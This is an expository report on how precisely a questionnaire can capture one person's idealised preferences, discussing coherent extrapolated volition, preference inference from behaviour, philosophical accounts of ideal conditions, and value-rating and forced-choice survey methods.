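# Eliciting a Person's Idealised Preferences by Questionnaire, and How Precise the Result Can Be

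## Idealised preferences and the case for asking about them

A person's idealised preferences are those they would have under specified better conditions, such as fuller information, more time to think, or fewer contradictions among the things they want. They matter in AI research because some proposals for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want, would have a system serve these preferences instead of its user's current requests. Such a system would need a way to learn these preferences, and a questionnaire is one candidate. How precisely a questionnaire can capture one individual's idealised preferences is partly a philosophical question and partly a practical one, on which there is evidence from psychometrics (the study of psychological measurement), experimental economics and medicine.

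### Decisions and volitions

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) describes two boxes, A and B, only one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he wants the box with the diamond. A helper who knows where the diamond is and still gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

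Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in several ways: Fred would have been happier with B, he will predictably look back and wish he had picked it, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along and only guessed that it was A, and he would have chosen B had he known the facts. All four descriptions favour B in this example, but in other cases they can favour different choices. Someone who never learns what the other box held may be quite content with the wrong one, so contentment would favour A while full information still favoured B. Anyone who wants to measure a volition has to choose between such readings.

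Extrapolation means inferring, from facts about a person as they are, what they would want under better conditions. People do this for each other all the time. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the fridge. There is none, so you bring lemonade because you suppose the friend would have asked for it had they seen the shelf. Extrapolation can correct for more than missing facts. A person bent on revenge against another family might give it up after hearing the arguments about what revenge does to a society. Another person, who sincerely believes that kindness is their reason for wanting green shoes outlawed, would drop the campaign if they saw how much of it was bitterness towards the people who wear them. For a single person, then, the better conditions are knowing more,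 considering more arguments and knowing oneself better, and perhaps having more self-control.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal to work out the idealised preferences of humanity as a whole and have a very powerful AI act on them. His 2004 essay describes these as what humanity would want if people had more knowledge, could think faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky treated the details as provisional, and a note in the essay says that it had gone out of date within two days. Arbital describes CEV as far too complicated for a project's first advanced AI, and as a goal for the second at the earliest.

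This report is about one person's idealised preferences, before they are merged with anyone else's. Much of the debate about CEV concerns the merging, and who loses out when people's wishes conflict. (People on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion happens, often use "CEV" in the individual sense.) Leaving out the merger removes the political problem but makes measurement harder, because errors can't average out across many people. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to predict some wishes of a whole population with much greater statistical reliability than those of any one member, and that even crude models of individuals, based on very little information, might get some of the collective answer right.

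The same essay describes three quantities, which Yudkowsky called ad hoc, that help show what could go wrong for one person. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Box B is a very short distance from Fred. A wish he would accept only after years of education is far more distant, and a wish he could never understand is more distant still.

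### Why ask, when one could watch

Yudkowsky imagined an AI extrapolating from a complete readout of someone's brain, or at least an approximate model of their mind. Without anything like that readout, the available evidence is what people do, what they have written, and what they say when asked.

People's actions reflect both what they want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that learned from this person's habits could predict their smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. The paper's method tries to infer wants and errors together. It allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward $d$ days away is multiplied by something like $1/(1+d)$. Someone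 who discounts this way takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow. They also prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, but switch to the 100 when day 30 arrives.

In one test, a simulated diner who walks past tempting shops ends up at a doughnut chain twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the diner prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues assigns a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café. That is a better inference, but 0.59 is not far from 0.5, so three observed choices leave the diner's preference uncertain.

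More observation would narrow the possibilities in this case, since the method already assumes which kinds of error people make. Without such assumptions, no amount of observation can determine what a person wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$, which is what they want, and a planner $p$, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases. An observer sees the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore $R$ and always output $\pi$.

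Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either, because silly planners like the one just described are among the simplest available. For any sensible pair $(p, R)$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so a person who wants the opposite of $R$ and pursues it perfectly backwards behaves the same as one described by $(p, R)$, and the description is about as short. To choose between the two, an observer needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which cannot be inferred from the behaviour.

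This result applies to questionnaires too. Saying "I wish I could quit" is behaviour like any other, and a perverse enough planner could produce it. But a questionnaire openly relies on an assumption of the required kind, that people's own statements about which of their acts are mistakes are evidence of what they want. Most of us assume this about each other in ordinary life. A questionnaire can also cover situations the person has never faced, which matters when future decisions will be new ones.

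Most people have not written enough for their existing writings to save them the effort of a questionnaire. The essayist Gwern, in *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, points out that language models contain information about prolific online authors and almost nobody else, and that collecting "tens of millions of words per person" is usually infeasible. Survey evidence fits this. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 49% of adult social media users in the UK now post, share or comment, against 61% in 2024, though a change in method makes the trend only indicative. Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of all tweets by US adults in the summer of 2021. Emails and private messages would add a good deal of text for people willing to share them.

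Having a person's writing doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models given a person's own writing could fill in personality questionnaires as that person would. In many configurations, the predictions stayed close to what one would guess about people in general. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but a limited one. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern complains that current chatbots imitate Gwern's style badly despite having millions of words to go on, and blames the way companies train them into a single stock personality. If Gwern is right, better training could fix part of the shortfall.

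Interviews are a middle option. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project that built models of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Each interview produced about 6,500 words, less than a thousandth of the amount of text Gwern had in mind. So little text can still be useful because whoever writes the questions chooses what it covers.

The kind of question also matters. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. An agent given the 13 choices predicted 74% of the person's later choices, compared with 71% for an agent given the written instructions. As few as two choices did as well as the instructions. The 13 lottery pairs were set questions with fixed answers, in effect a short questionnaire, so the study compares two kinds of question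 rather than watching people with asking them. People in the study communicated more by answering concrete cases than by describing their preferences in general terms. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the better one no more often than chance would predict, within the study's margin of error.

Another reason to ask Fred, apart from accuracy, is that it at least gives him the chance to disagree. Yudkowsky warns that people who extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree are usually unreliable and sometimes meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter between humans.

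### The respondent and the target

The questionnaire is meant to find out what Fred would want if he knew more and had thought longer. That better-informed Fred does not exist, so only Fred as he is now can fill in the form.

This hardly matters for the diamond, because we can tell Fred where it is, ask again, and his answer changes to B. Most decisions that people would like an AI to make for them are harder. In Yudkowsky's harder version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from an invented island who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what he would want an AI's code to look like. Teaching him enough to answer would take years, different courses of teaching might lead to different answers, and today's Fred might not recognise the man who gave them. He can still say something useful now. If someone explained the idea to him, he would say that he does not want a machine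 to cover the solar system in paperclips.

Another of Yudkowsky's cases shows a further weakness of self-report. Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Fred believes this explanation, but it is a rationalisation, and his real motive is hatred. A questionnaire that asked for his reasons would record the false one. It could easily record his belief that hatred is never a good reason to kill, but his answers would leave out the hatred that makes this principle apply to his plan.

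Asking people about their preferences may also change those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system, so there may be no settled preference to find. On that view, a person who reconsiders an answer could be discovering what they wanted or forming a new preference, and their answers on the questionnaire would look the same either way.

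All this makes claims about idealised preferences difficult to check. Someone who predicts Fred's next actual choice can wait to see what he chooses, as Ellis and Huang did. But nobody can observe what a fully informed Fred would choose, so the evidence has to be indirect.

### Measuring with a bathroom scale

Several words for the quality of a measurement are easy to run together, and a bathroom scale keeps them apart.

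*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores between people that is stable rather than random error. Suppose a scale's readings vary by half a kilogram from one weighing to the next. For a family whose members weigh between 55 and 95 kilograms, nearly all the variation in the readings is real, so reliability is high. The same scale has low reliability for a group of boxers who all weigh within a few hundred grams of each other, because most of the variation in their readings is error. This is one reason the course notes *Validity & Reliability* remind readers that these properties hold only in a specific context.

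*Validity* is the degree to which an instrument measures what its makers say it measures. In their statistics textbook, Navarro and Foxcroft imagine someone who holds a sack of potatoes every time they step on the scale, so the reading is consistent but never the person's weight. A steady error doesn't always make an instrument invalid. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate* explains that a scale can be biased, reading too high every time, and still be a valid way to measure weight, because the reading can be corrected. It is worse for an instrument to measure the wrong quantity, as in nineteenth-century attempts to judge intelligence by the volume of the skull. Asking Fred which box he wants can have this problem. If he is asked on ten successive days, he will say A every time, which is a perfect measure of his decision but a wrong measure of his volition.

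*Precision* is how narrow a range of possibilities remains after a measurement. If a scale shows whole kilograms and is otherwise sound, a reading of 70 means the weight is between 69.5 and 70.5. *Resolution* is the smallest difference the instrument can detect. This scale can separate 70 from 72 but not 70.1 from 70.3. Adding decimal places to the display would not correct a reading that is wrong for some other reason. With preferences, the possibilities are whole sets of wants. One possible Fred would give up a tenth of his income for a shorter commute, and another would give up an eighth. If both would answer every item (question) the same way, the questionnaire cannot distinguish them.

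### The order of the work

Getting from questions to a usable account of someone's idealised preferences takes several steps, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones.

1. Fix the target. Say which better conditions count, since "what Fred would want" has no definite answer until somebody says how much this Fred knows and how long he has thought.
2. Ask. Choose the items and record the first answers, meaning those the person gives before any prompting to reflect.
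3. Have the person reconsider, by a procedure laid down in advance, after new information or after seeing where their answers conflict. The reconsidered answers are the nearest thing to the target that anyone can observe.
4. Measure the error, for instance by putting the same questions again some weeks later.
5. Check validity: look for evidence that the answers track what the person would want under the stated conditions, and not their mood, the wording, or a wish to look respectable.
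6. Build a model of the person, any system that predicts the individual's other answers or choices, and test it on answers kept back from it. *Synthetic Personalities* calls every such model a lossy representation, because no set of inputs fully captures anyone.
7. Judge whether the result is precise enough for the decision at hand. A rough account of Fred's tastes may do for choosing his dinner and be useless for deciding whether to keep him on a ventilator.

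## Deciding what the answers are meant to establish

Fred's employer offers him a four-day week at four-fifths of his pay, and he says no. Then he works out what the cut would do to his take-home pay and pension, thinks about it for a week, and says yes. Whether his second answer could be wrong depends on what the people running the questionnaire take it to be.

### Three roles for an answer

Researchers might let the answer *define* the preference. Fred's idealised preference is then whatever he says at the end of the agreed procedure. The interviewer might still give him a false pension figure, or Fred might tick the wrong box or lie. But if both follow the procedure properly and Fred says what he thinks, his answer can't be wrong. If he says the opposite a month later, either his preference has changed or the procedure was too loose to define a single preference.

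They might instead treat the answer as *evidence* of a preference that exists whether or not anyone asks about it. In that case Fred can answer sincerely and carefully and still be wrong. He might picture himself painting on Fridays when he would really spend them doing laundry. Averaging his answers over several months would reduce the random error, but not a mistake he makes every time.

Or the answer might be *input* to further extrapolation. A statistician or an AI takes Fred's yes, adds his other answers and his habit of underestimating what he spends, and concludes that on full information he would keep the fifth day. Fred's considered yes was then wrong about his idealised preference, even though it was good data. Errors can arise because the record misstates how Fred sees things, or because someone draws a bad inference from an accurate record. Biased answers need not do any harm.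 If the statistician knows that Fred always overrates free time, Fred's honest overstatement is more useful than an answer he has tried to correct himself.

If the role of the answers is left open, no result could count against the questionnaire, because steady answers could be taken as evidence that it was accurate, and shifting answers as evidence that Fred was growing as a person.

The defining role makes most sense where people construct a preference as they answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses language models to guide people through reflection, holds that people do this in new situations. But it also describes reflection as turning latent values into preferences, and a person could misread a latent value. Before he saw the questionnaire, Fred may have had no view about Fridays off but already cared about his health and his children.

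### Four accounts of better conditions

Philosophers have proposed several versions of the better-informed Fred, and the differences between them affect what a questionnaire should ask.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at moments when they bear on the desire, and nobody tells them what to value. Brandt limited the facts to those available from the science and public evidence of the day, so the person need not be omniscient. He expected the process to weaken some desires, such as those that rest on false beliefs or that early deprivation has exaggerated. If Fred clings to full pay because his family was once poor, repeated reminders of his savings might weaken that desire. If they didn't, the desire would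 be rational by Brandt's standard, even if it seemed odd to other people.

Peter Railton treats the better-informed version of a person as an adviser to the actual one. In *Moral Realism* (1986) he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and wants milk because it is familiar. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A Lonnie who knew everything about his own body and circumstances would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton counts what the adviser wants for the actual person, which can differ from what the adviser wants for himself. For example, a fully informed Fred would not need a financial consultant, but he might well want the actual Fred to hire one.

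Michael Smith gives advice a similar role, and uses a borrowed example to show why. A man has just lost badly at squash. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But he is so angry that he would hit his opponent with the racket if he got close, so his fully rational self would want him to leave the court. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has worked their desires into a coherent, mutually supporting set. Smith believed that everyone who managed this would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, a bold claim that a questionnaire for one person doesn't need.

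David Lewis argues in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for Lewis means the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Fred would have to imagine an ordinary wet Friday in February with nothing planned, because a table of pension figures would not be enough.

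Suppose Fred has done his week of thinking. On a form based on Brandt, he would report what he now wants. On one based on Railton, he would report what he would want a man in his position to want, if that man hadn't done the reading. On one based on Lewis, he would say whether he is glad to want the free day, and on one based on Smith, he would first sort out the conflicts among his answers. His answers could easily differ from form to form. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommends theories of this general kind as a starting point for the ethics of advanced AI, so a designer still has to choose among them.

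In all four accounts the ideal person's attitude settles the question, but the actual Fred fills in the form. His answer is therefore at best evidence of what his ideal self would want. Answers can define the target only if a real person can meet the ideal conditions.

### One short step

Stuart Armstrong has proposed conditions that a real person comes close to meeting. He points out in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that most of a person's preferences are not in mind at any given moment. Someone concentrating on an argument isn't thinking about their taste in music, though a question would bring it to mind at once. Armstrong defines a hypothetical as a short intervention that causes a person to imagine a situation and judge it, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. The person doesn't have to answer aloud.

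Armstrong writes the judgement as a function of two imagined situations, which we can call $J(A,B)$. Its sign shows which one the person prefers, its size shows how strongly, and swapping the situations flips the sign, so $J(B,A) = -J(A,B)$. The function is undefined for some pairs, since nobody has compared every situation with every other. A commenter objected that a person may prefer an apple to an orange today and the orange tomorrow, which seems to break the sign rule. The reply was that this preference is conditional, so the full description of the situation should include what the person ate the day before. That works, but only if someone notices that the earlier meal is relevant.

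*One-step* hypotheticals present the person with a new problem. Armstrong's examples include the trolley problem and whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today. He calls this the "very first tentative step" of coherent extrapolated volition. These questions are only about how the person would react on first meeting the problem, not what they would think if they were cleverer.

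The intervention has to be short, and it has to be the first in its period, which Armstrong suggests might be a week. Both rules are meant to stop the questioner from changing the person. In a 100-item questionnaire, only the first item meets the second rule, because the person has already answered questions by the time they reach the other 99. At one item a week, the questionnaire would take nearly two years, and by then Fred might have changed for other reasons. Armstrong wants an AI to estimate what the full set of interventions would have shown, and doesn't expect anyone to run them all. A real questionnaire would therefore give the AI a small and slightly contaminated sample.

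Armstrong was asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them, and he answered "a bit of both". He expects changes in wording and timing to produce more contradictions among these answers than among answers to everyday questions. He also treats the pattern of contradictions as information. If Fred favours Neanderthal rights when the question mentions families and opposes them when it mentions taxes, we learn which considerations influence him.

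These reactions feed a larger programme, in which Armstrong wants to combine a person's partial preferences into a single utility function (numbers assigned to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers). A partial preference compares two situations along one line and leaves everything else out, as in "I wish I were rich". The first job is to collect such preferences along with their strengths. Then one groups similar ones, extends each group so that it applies to situations the person never considered, and puts them on a common scale. Adding them up gives something of the form

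$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n,$$

where each $u$ scores outcomes by one concern and each $w$ is the weight of that concern. Preferences about preferences come in by changing the weights. Say Fred's concern for money has weight 3 and his concern for free time weight 2, and that keeping the fifth day gains him one unit of money and taking it off gains him one unit of time. He keeps the fifth day, 3 against 2. If he also wishes that he cared less about money, and this wish is strong enough to halve that weight, he takes the day off, 2 against 1.5. (These numbers are invented, and choosing them in a real case is most of the work.)

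This treats Fred's answers as inputs. Armstrong wants the result to drop preferences that depend on factual mistakes, but he doesn't want it to improve Fred's character. A selfish person gets a selfish utility function, unless they have a strong enough wish to be less selfish. Armstrong also says that the method constructs the function rather than discovering it, and that many other ways of combining the pieces would do. So two competent teams with the same answers from Fred could arrive at different functions without either making a mistake. He hopes that any reasonable version would avoid disasters, which is a much weaker requirement than getting Fred's working week right.

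Extending a preference to unfamiliar situations may be the hardest part. Somebody who wants conscious creatures to be happy might have to say whether a strange physical system is conscious, and their answers about dogs and children don't settle that. Armstrong also expects that if a machine told us what we really prefer, most of us would reply "no!", partly because we dislike being told.

### A very long one

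Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, puts the person through far more reflection than anyone could do in a lifetime. *Indirect normativity*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the general idea. The designers specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing them down.

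Christiano defines the AI's goal in two steps. He first defines one particular person's brain mathematically, as a model that accounts for data such as scans of it. He then supposes that this brain lives in a simulated environment with unlimited time and computing power, where it can think, build tools and create company for itself. The AI's goal is whatever the brain eventually settles on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this with defining $n$ as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is an exact definition even though nobody is going to compute $n$. An AI would have to estimate what the brain would settle on, much as we can reason about primes without listing them.

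A shorter version appears in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, also by Christiano. The utility of a possible world $w$ is

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be, after an idealised process of reflection.}$$

He then replaces worlds with actions, which are more familiar. Judging an entire world might take people so much thought that they became very different from who they are today. Questionnaire writers could do the same, since Fred is a better judge of next year's working week than of two complete futures. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano looks for a procedure that would return the "right" answer to any question, and adds that he would be happy with a very good one.

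Christiano thought the 2012 definition was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the forum discussion of the proposal, readers described several ways the simulated person could go wrong. Someone confined for decades to answer one moral question might become resentful or ill and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could begin by making the environment very pleasant and creating a community to work with. Others thought this moved the problem elsewhere, because early choices about the environment could shape all later ones, unlimited pleasure might lead to endless procrastination, and one person would have to keep their own values from drifting while building a whole society.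 Christiano agreed that values might change in other ways, for example when the person realised they existed only in a hypothetical.

Another objection in that discussion matters more for questionnaires. Suppose we replace the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition is still exact, since in principle one could search for the data that fit the code. But an AI that had only the definition could conclude nothing from it, not even that the person would object to torture. So an exact definition of Fred's idealised preferences can be useless to anyone without ordinary evidence about him, such as his answers to a questionnaire.

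### What these accounts take for granted

Suppose it is true that a better-informed Fred would take the four-day week. To get from there to "so that is what Fred really wants", one has to assume that:

- a single mind could know the alternatives well enough to compare them;
- that mind's preferences have authority over Fred as he is;
- careful reflection would end in the same place whichever route it took;
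- what comes out at the end is a ranking.

David Sobel argued against the idea of a single all-knowing mind in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). For many lives, a description isn't enough to tell you what living them is like. Yet if somebody lived them one after another, each would alter how the next one felt. Someone who had sampled ten other lives couldn't have the experience of an Amish woman who has never known any other way of life. Wiping the memory between lives and restoring everything at the end would leave the person comparing recollections that made sense only within outlooks they couldn't hold together. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that people take in a life through a particular temperament and set of concerns. A Fred who could appreciate every life would need traits very unlike Fred's, and it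 is unclear why the real Fred should defer to him.

This problem is serious for anyone comparing whole lives, but much smaller for the four-day week, because Fred could try each arrangement for three months and still be recognisably the same person. Brandt's limit on the facts also helps, but anyone who adopts it can no longer claim to be asking what Fred would want if he knew everything.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) generalises Rosati's question about authority. If you want to know the time, you ask someone whose watch works, because there is a correct time and a good watch is more likely to show it. The same reasoning justifies asking questions under careful conditions when the answers are evidence of a preference that exists independently of them. But if a free Friday is good for Fred only because he would want it, there is no independent fact that better conditions could help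 him get right, so it is unclear why we shouldn't go by what he wants now.

Sobel replies that a want is directed at something. If Fred wants a free Friday because he has a false picture of it, information lets him react to the real thing. This seems right, and it covers the case of the diamond in the wrong box. It supports the other usual corrections less well, because calm and consistency don't obviously give Fred a truer picture of Fridays. Someone who wants to include them could ask Fred which sorts of change he would trust in himself. Many people would say they trust their rested judgement over their angry one. Others would say they only see what matters when they are angry, and some would give different answers on different days.

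The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has also raised the worry that different ways of idealising a person can produce different preferences. In one of his examples, a novel that contains no falsehoods reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this change brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards. "Full information" seems to require that the altruist's ideal self read it, but requiring this already favours the later judgement over the earlier one.

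The forum post *Alignment* proposes telling an AI to do what a chosen person would have wanted after considering the matter carefully for a while. One long reply collects objections, including that someone's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they come to trust it, so small accidents early on could grow into large differences later. Another commenter accepts that values depend on the path but does not think this is fatal, since many different endpoints might all be very good by the standards of the people concerned. A third guesses that modest extrapolation (someone twice as clever, thinking for ten times as long, with ten times the information) is fairly stable, even if unlimited extrapolation never converges.

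That guess is plausible, but nobody in the thread offered evidence for it. It would be hard to test on Fred alone, because repeating the procedure with the arguments in a different order wouldn't let him hear them for the first time again. Researchers can vary the order between people to learn how much it matters on average, but for Fred himself they can only record the order he was given.

### Whether a ranking is the right thing to look for

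*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues most directly against the assumption that reflection ends in a ranking. It argues that a preference is a very thin description of what somebody cares about, because it puts one option above another and leaves out why. Fred's yes could come from wanting time with his children or from wanting to see less of his manager. These reasons produce the same answer today but different answers once the manager leaves, so a model that is given only the answer will extend it badly to new cases.

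In their alternative picture, a decision has three stages. A person *evaluates* the options separately by each thing that matters to them, *commensurates* these evaluations (weighs them against one another where they can), and then *decides*. People often build the preference in the second stage, on the spot and for that context.

Sometimes a person can't weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. The usual way to tell whether options are incomparable or tied is to improve one slightly. If they were exactly equal, an extra hundred pounds a year would make the person prefer the improved option, but if they are incomparable it probably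 won't. A form that makes people pick one option will record a preference in either case. A utility function can't represent incomparability, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal, which means a tie, or unequal, which means a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention formats that can, such as giving each option a range of values or a separate score for each concern.

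Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when someone changes their mind because they have learned something. But people also change through drift, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by adapting to bad circumstances, and their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should instead aim to meet the standards for a good assistant that the people affected would agree on. A good assistant helps a person make a hard choice without pretending to know the answer.

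This argument weakens the case for a single number that sums up Fred across his whole life, but asking him questions is still useful. The authors accept that even a good assistant has to learn what each user prefers, and that one scale is reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people do trade one thing against another. A questionnaire should therefore cover a narrow range of choices, ask for reasons, and let people say that they can't compare two options.

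Few alignment researchers seem to have taken up this debate. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. They also found that 82% used preferences in place of values, while 9% based values on principles. About 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 53% treated values as unchanging.

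These percentages come from frequently cited papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four influential works, several of which are about training AI on people's choices between outputs. Such a sample will lean towards preferences, and it can't show what researchers have written since. The raters also disagreed a good deal. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures they list for individual questions average about 70%. Pairs of raters agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, which isn't far above chance when most papers get the same verdict. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. So preferences do seem to dominate in these papers, but the exact share that leave values undefined seems unreliable.

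### Writing the target down

A questionnaire's designers can make most of these choices before they write any items. The easiest one to forget is which time's preferences to use. *Constructive Alignment* measures endorsement by how dissatisfied a person would be with the course of events, judged by the preferences they hold at some final time $T$. Dissatisfaction is high if they can see a readily available change that they would have preferred. The result depends on $T$, so someone has to choose it. Fred may be delighted with his free Fridays at 53 but regret them at 70, with a smaller pension.

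They also have to specify when the reconsidering ends. Ending it when Fred's answers stop changing is easier to apply than ending it "when he has thought enough", which nobody can check. But his answers may also stop changing because he remembers what he said last time or is bored with the question. Here is one way to fill in the entries for him.

| Entry | Fred's case |
|---|---|
| Whose preferences | Fred's, at 52. His concern for his family counts as his own. His family's wishes and his employer's do not. |
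| Over what | Combinations of pay and working days in his present job, for the next three years. |
| Under which ideal conditions | He knows the effect on his take-home pay and pension, has worked each pattern for three months, has dealt with any contradictions in his answers, and is rested. |
| What he answers | "What is the lowest share of your full pay at which you would take the four-day week?" He can also say that he can't compare the two, and he gives his reasons. |
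| What the procedure supplies | A page of figures, conversations with one colleague who likes the four-day week and one who gave it up, and a week to think. |
| Role of the answer | Evidence, because Fred has not yet worked a four-day week. |
| Stopping rule | Stop when two reconsidered answers, a fortnight apart, differ by no more than two percentage points. After four rounds, stop anyway and record the range. |
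| Who judges the outcome | Fred at the end of the three years. |

Suppose his first answer is 90%, and his reconsidered answers are 79% and then 78%. Under the rule, the questioning ends there, and the employer's offer of 80% is just good enough. After three months of actual Fridays, he could still find that he was wrong.

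## Choosing the questions and turning answers into utilities

Fred answers the item in his table by naming the lowest share of his pay at which he would take the four-day week. His questioners could instead have asked him to rate the importance of leisure, choose between two described jobs, or write a paragraph about what work means to him. Some of these questions are much easier than others, but the easy ones tend to reveal less about what he would give up to get what he wants.

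### Rating what matters

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed the most widely used questionnaires for rating values. He distinguishes ten basic values, including power, security, self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and benevolence (the welfare of people one often deals with). He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

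In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 57 abstract terms, such as wealth or social justice, as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In Schwartz's later Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people, such as a man who thinks it important to be rich and own expensive things. For each portrait, they tick one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021) that the abstract survey requires people to have already put their values into words, while the portraits require only that they can recognise their values in someone else. The shortest version of the portrait questionnaire has 21 portraits and takes two to five minutes.

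Schwartz keeps the items general on purpose. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) discusses an older measure that classes people as "materialist" or not by the political goals they choose. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people classed as materialist changed substantially, and the direction depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time. General items avoid this problem, but they don't measure trade-offs. Fred can rate both security and enjoyment as very important without telling us whether he would give up a fifth of his pay for a free day.

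In a conference presentation, Soutar (2021) listed other weaknesses of ratings. People tend to rate most values as important, some favour the ends of the scale, and some give whichever answer sounds respectable. But ratings are easy to give, and a questionnaire can include many of them.

Because people use rating scales differently, Schwartz recommends correcting each score for the person's own average. The simplest way is to subtract that average, which is called centring. Suppose Fred rates security 6, enjoyment 5 and power 4, while a colleague rates them 4, 3 and 2. After centring, both have scores of +1, 0 and −1. Schwartz's reason is that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and therefore on how important each value is to a person relative to the others.

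Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that a person's average rating may carry real information, since someone who rates everything highly might be more guided by values in general. In their survey data from 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, ratings of self-direction correlated 0.23 with having a sense of direction in life, but only 0.11 after centring. This doesn't settle the matter, because people also rated their own sense of direction, so anyone who tends to agree with everything would score high on both. The dispute matters less for Fred alone, because centring takes the same amount off all his scores and so preserves their order and the gaps between them. It matters when somebody compares him with other people or gives his scores to a model trained on other people's.

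### Making people choose

A ranking prevents Fred from calling everything important. The psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to rank two lists of 18 abstract values each, a task that is hard work and, in Schwartz's view, too abstract for less educated respondents. In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere invented in 1988, the respondent sees only a few items at a time and picks the most and the least important. Four items form six pairs, and these two picks settle the order of five of them. If Fred picks family as most important and status as least, only the order of the other two items remains unknown.

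Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, applied a forced-choice version to a finer division of Schwartz's circle into 19 values. Comparing every pair of 19 values would take 171 comparisons, more than most people will complete. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* deliberately omits some comparisons to reduce the number.

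Forced choices show only relative importance, so a person who cares strongly about all ten values can give the same ranking as one who barely cares about any of them. Forced choices also produce an order where the person may not have one, which is the problem Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise.

### Letting people use their own words

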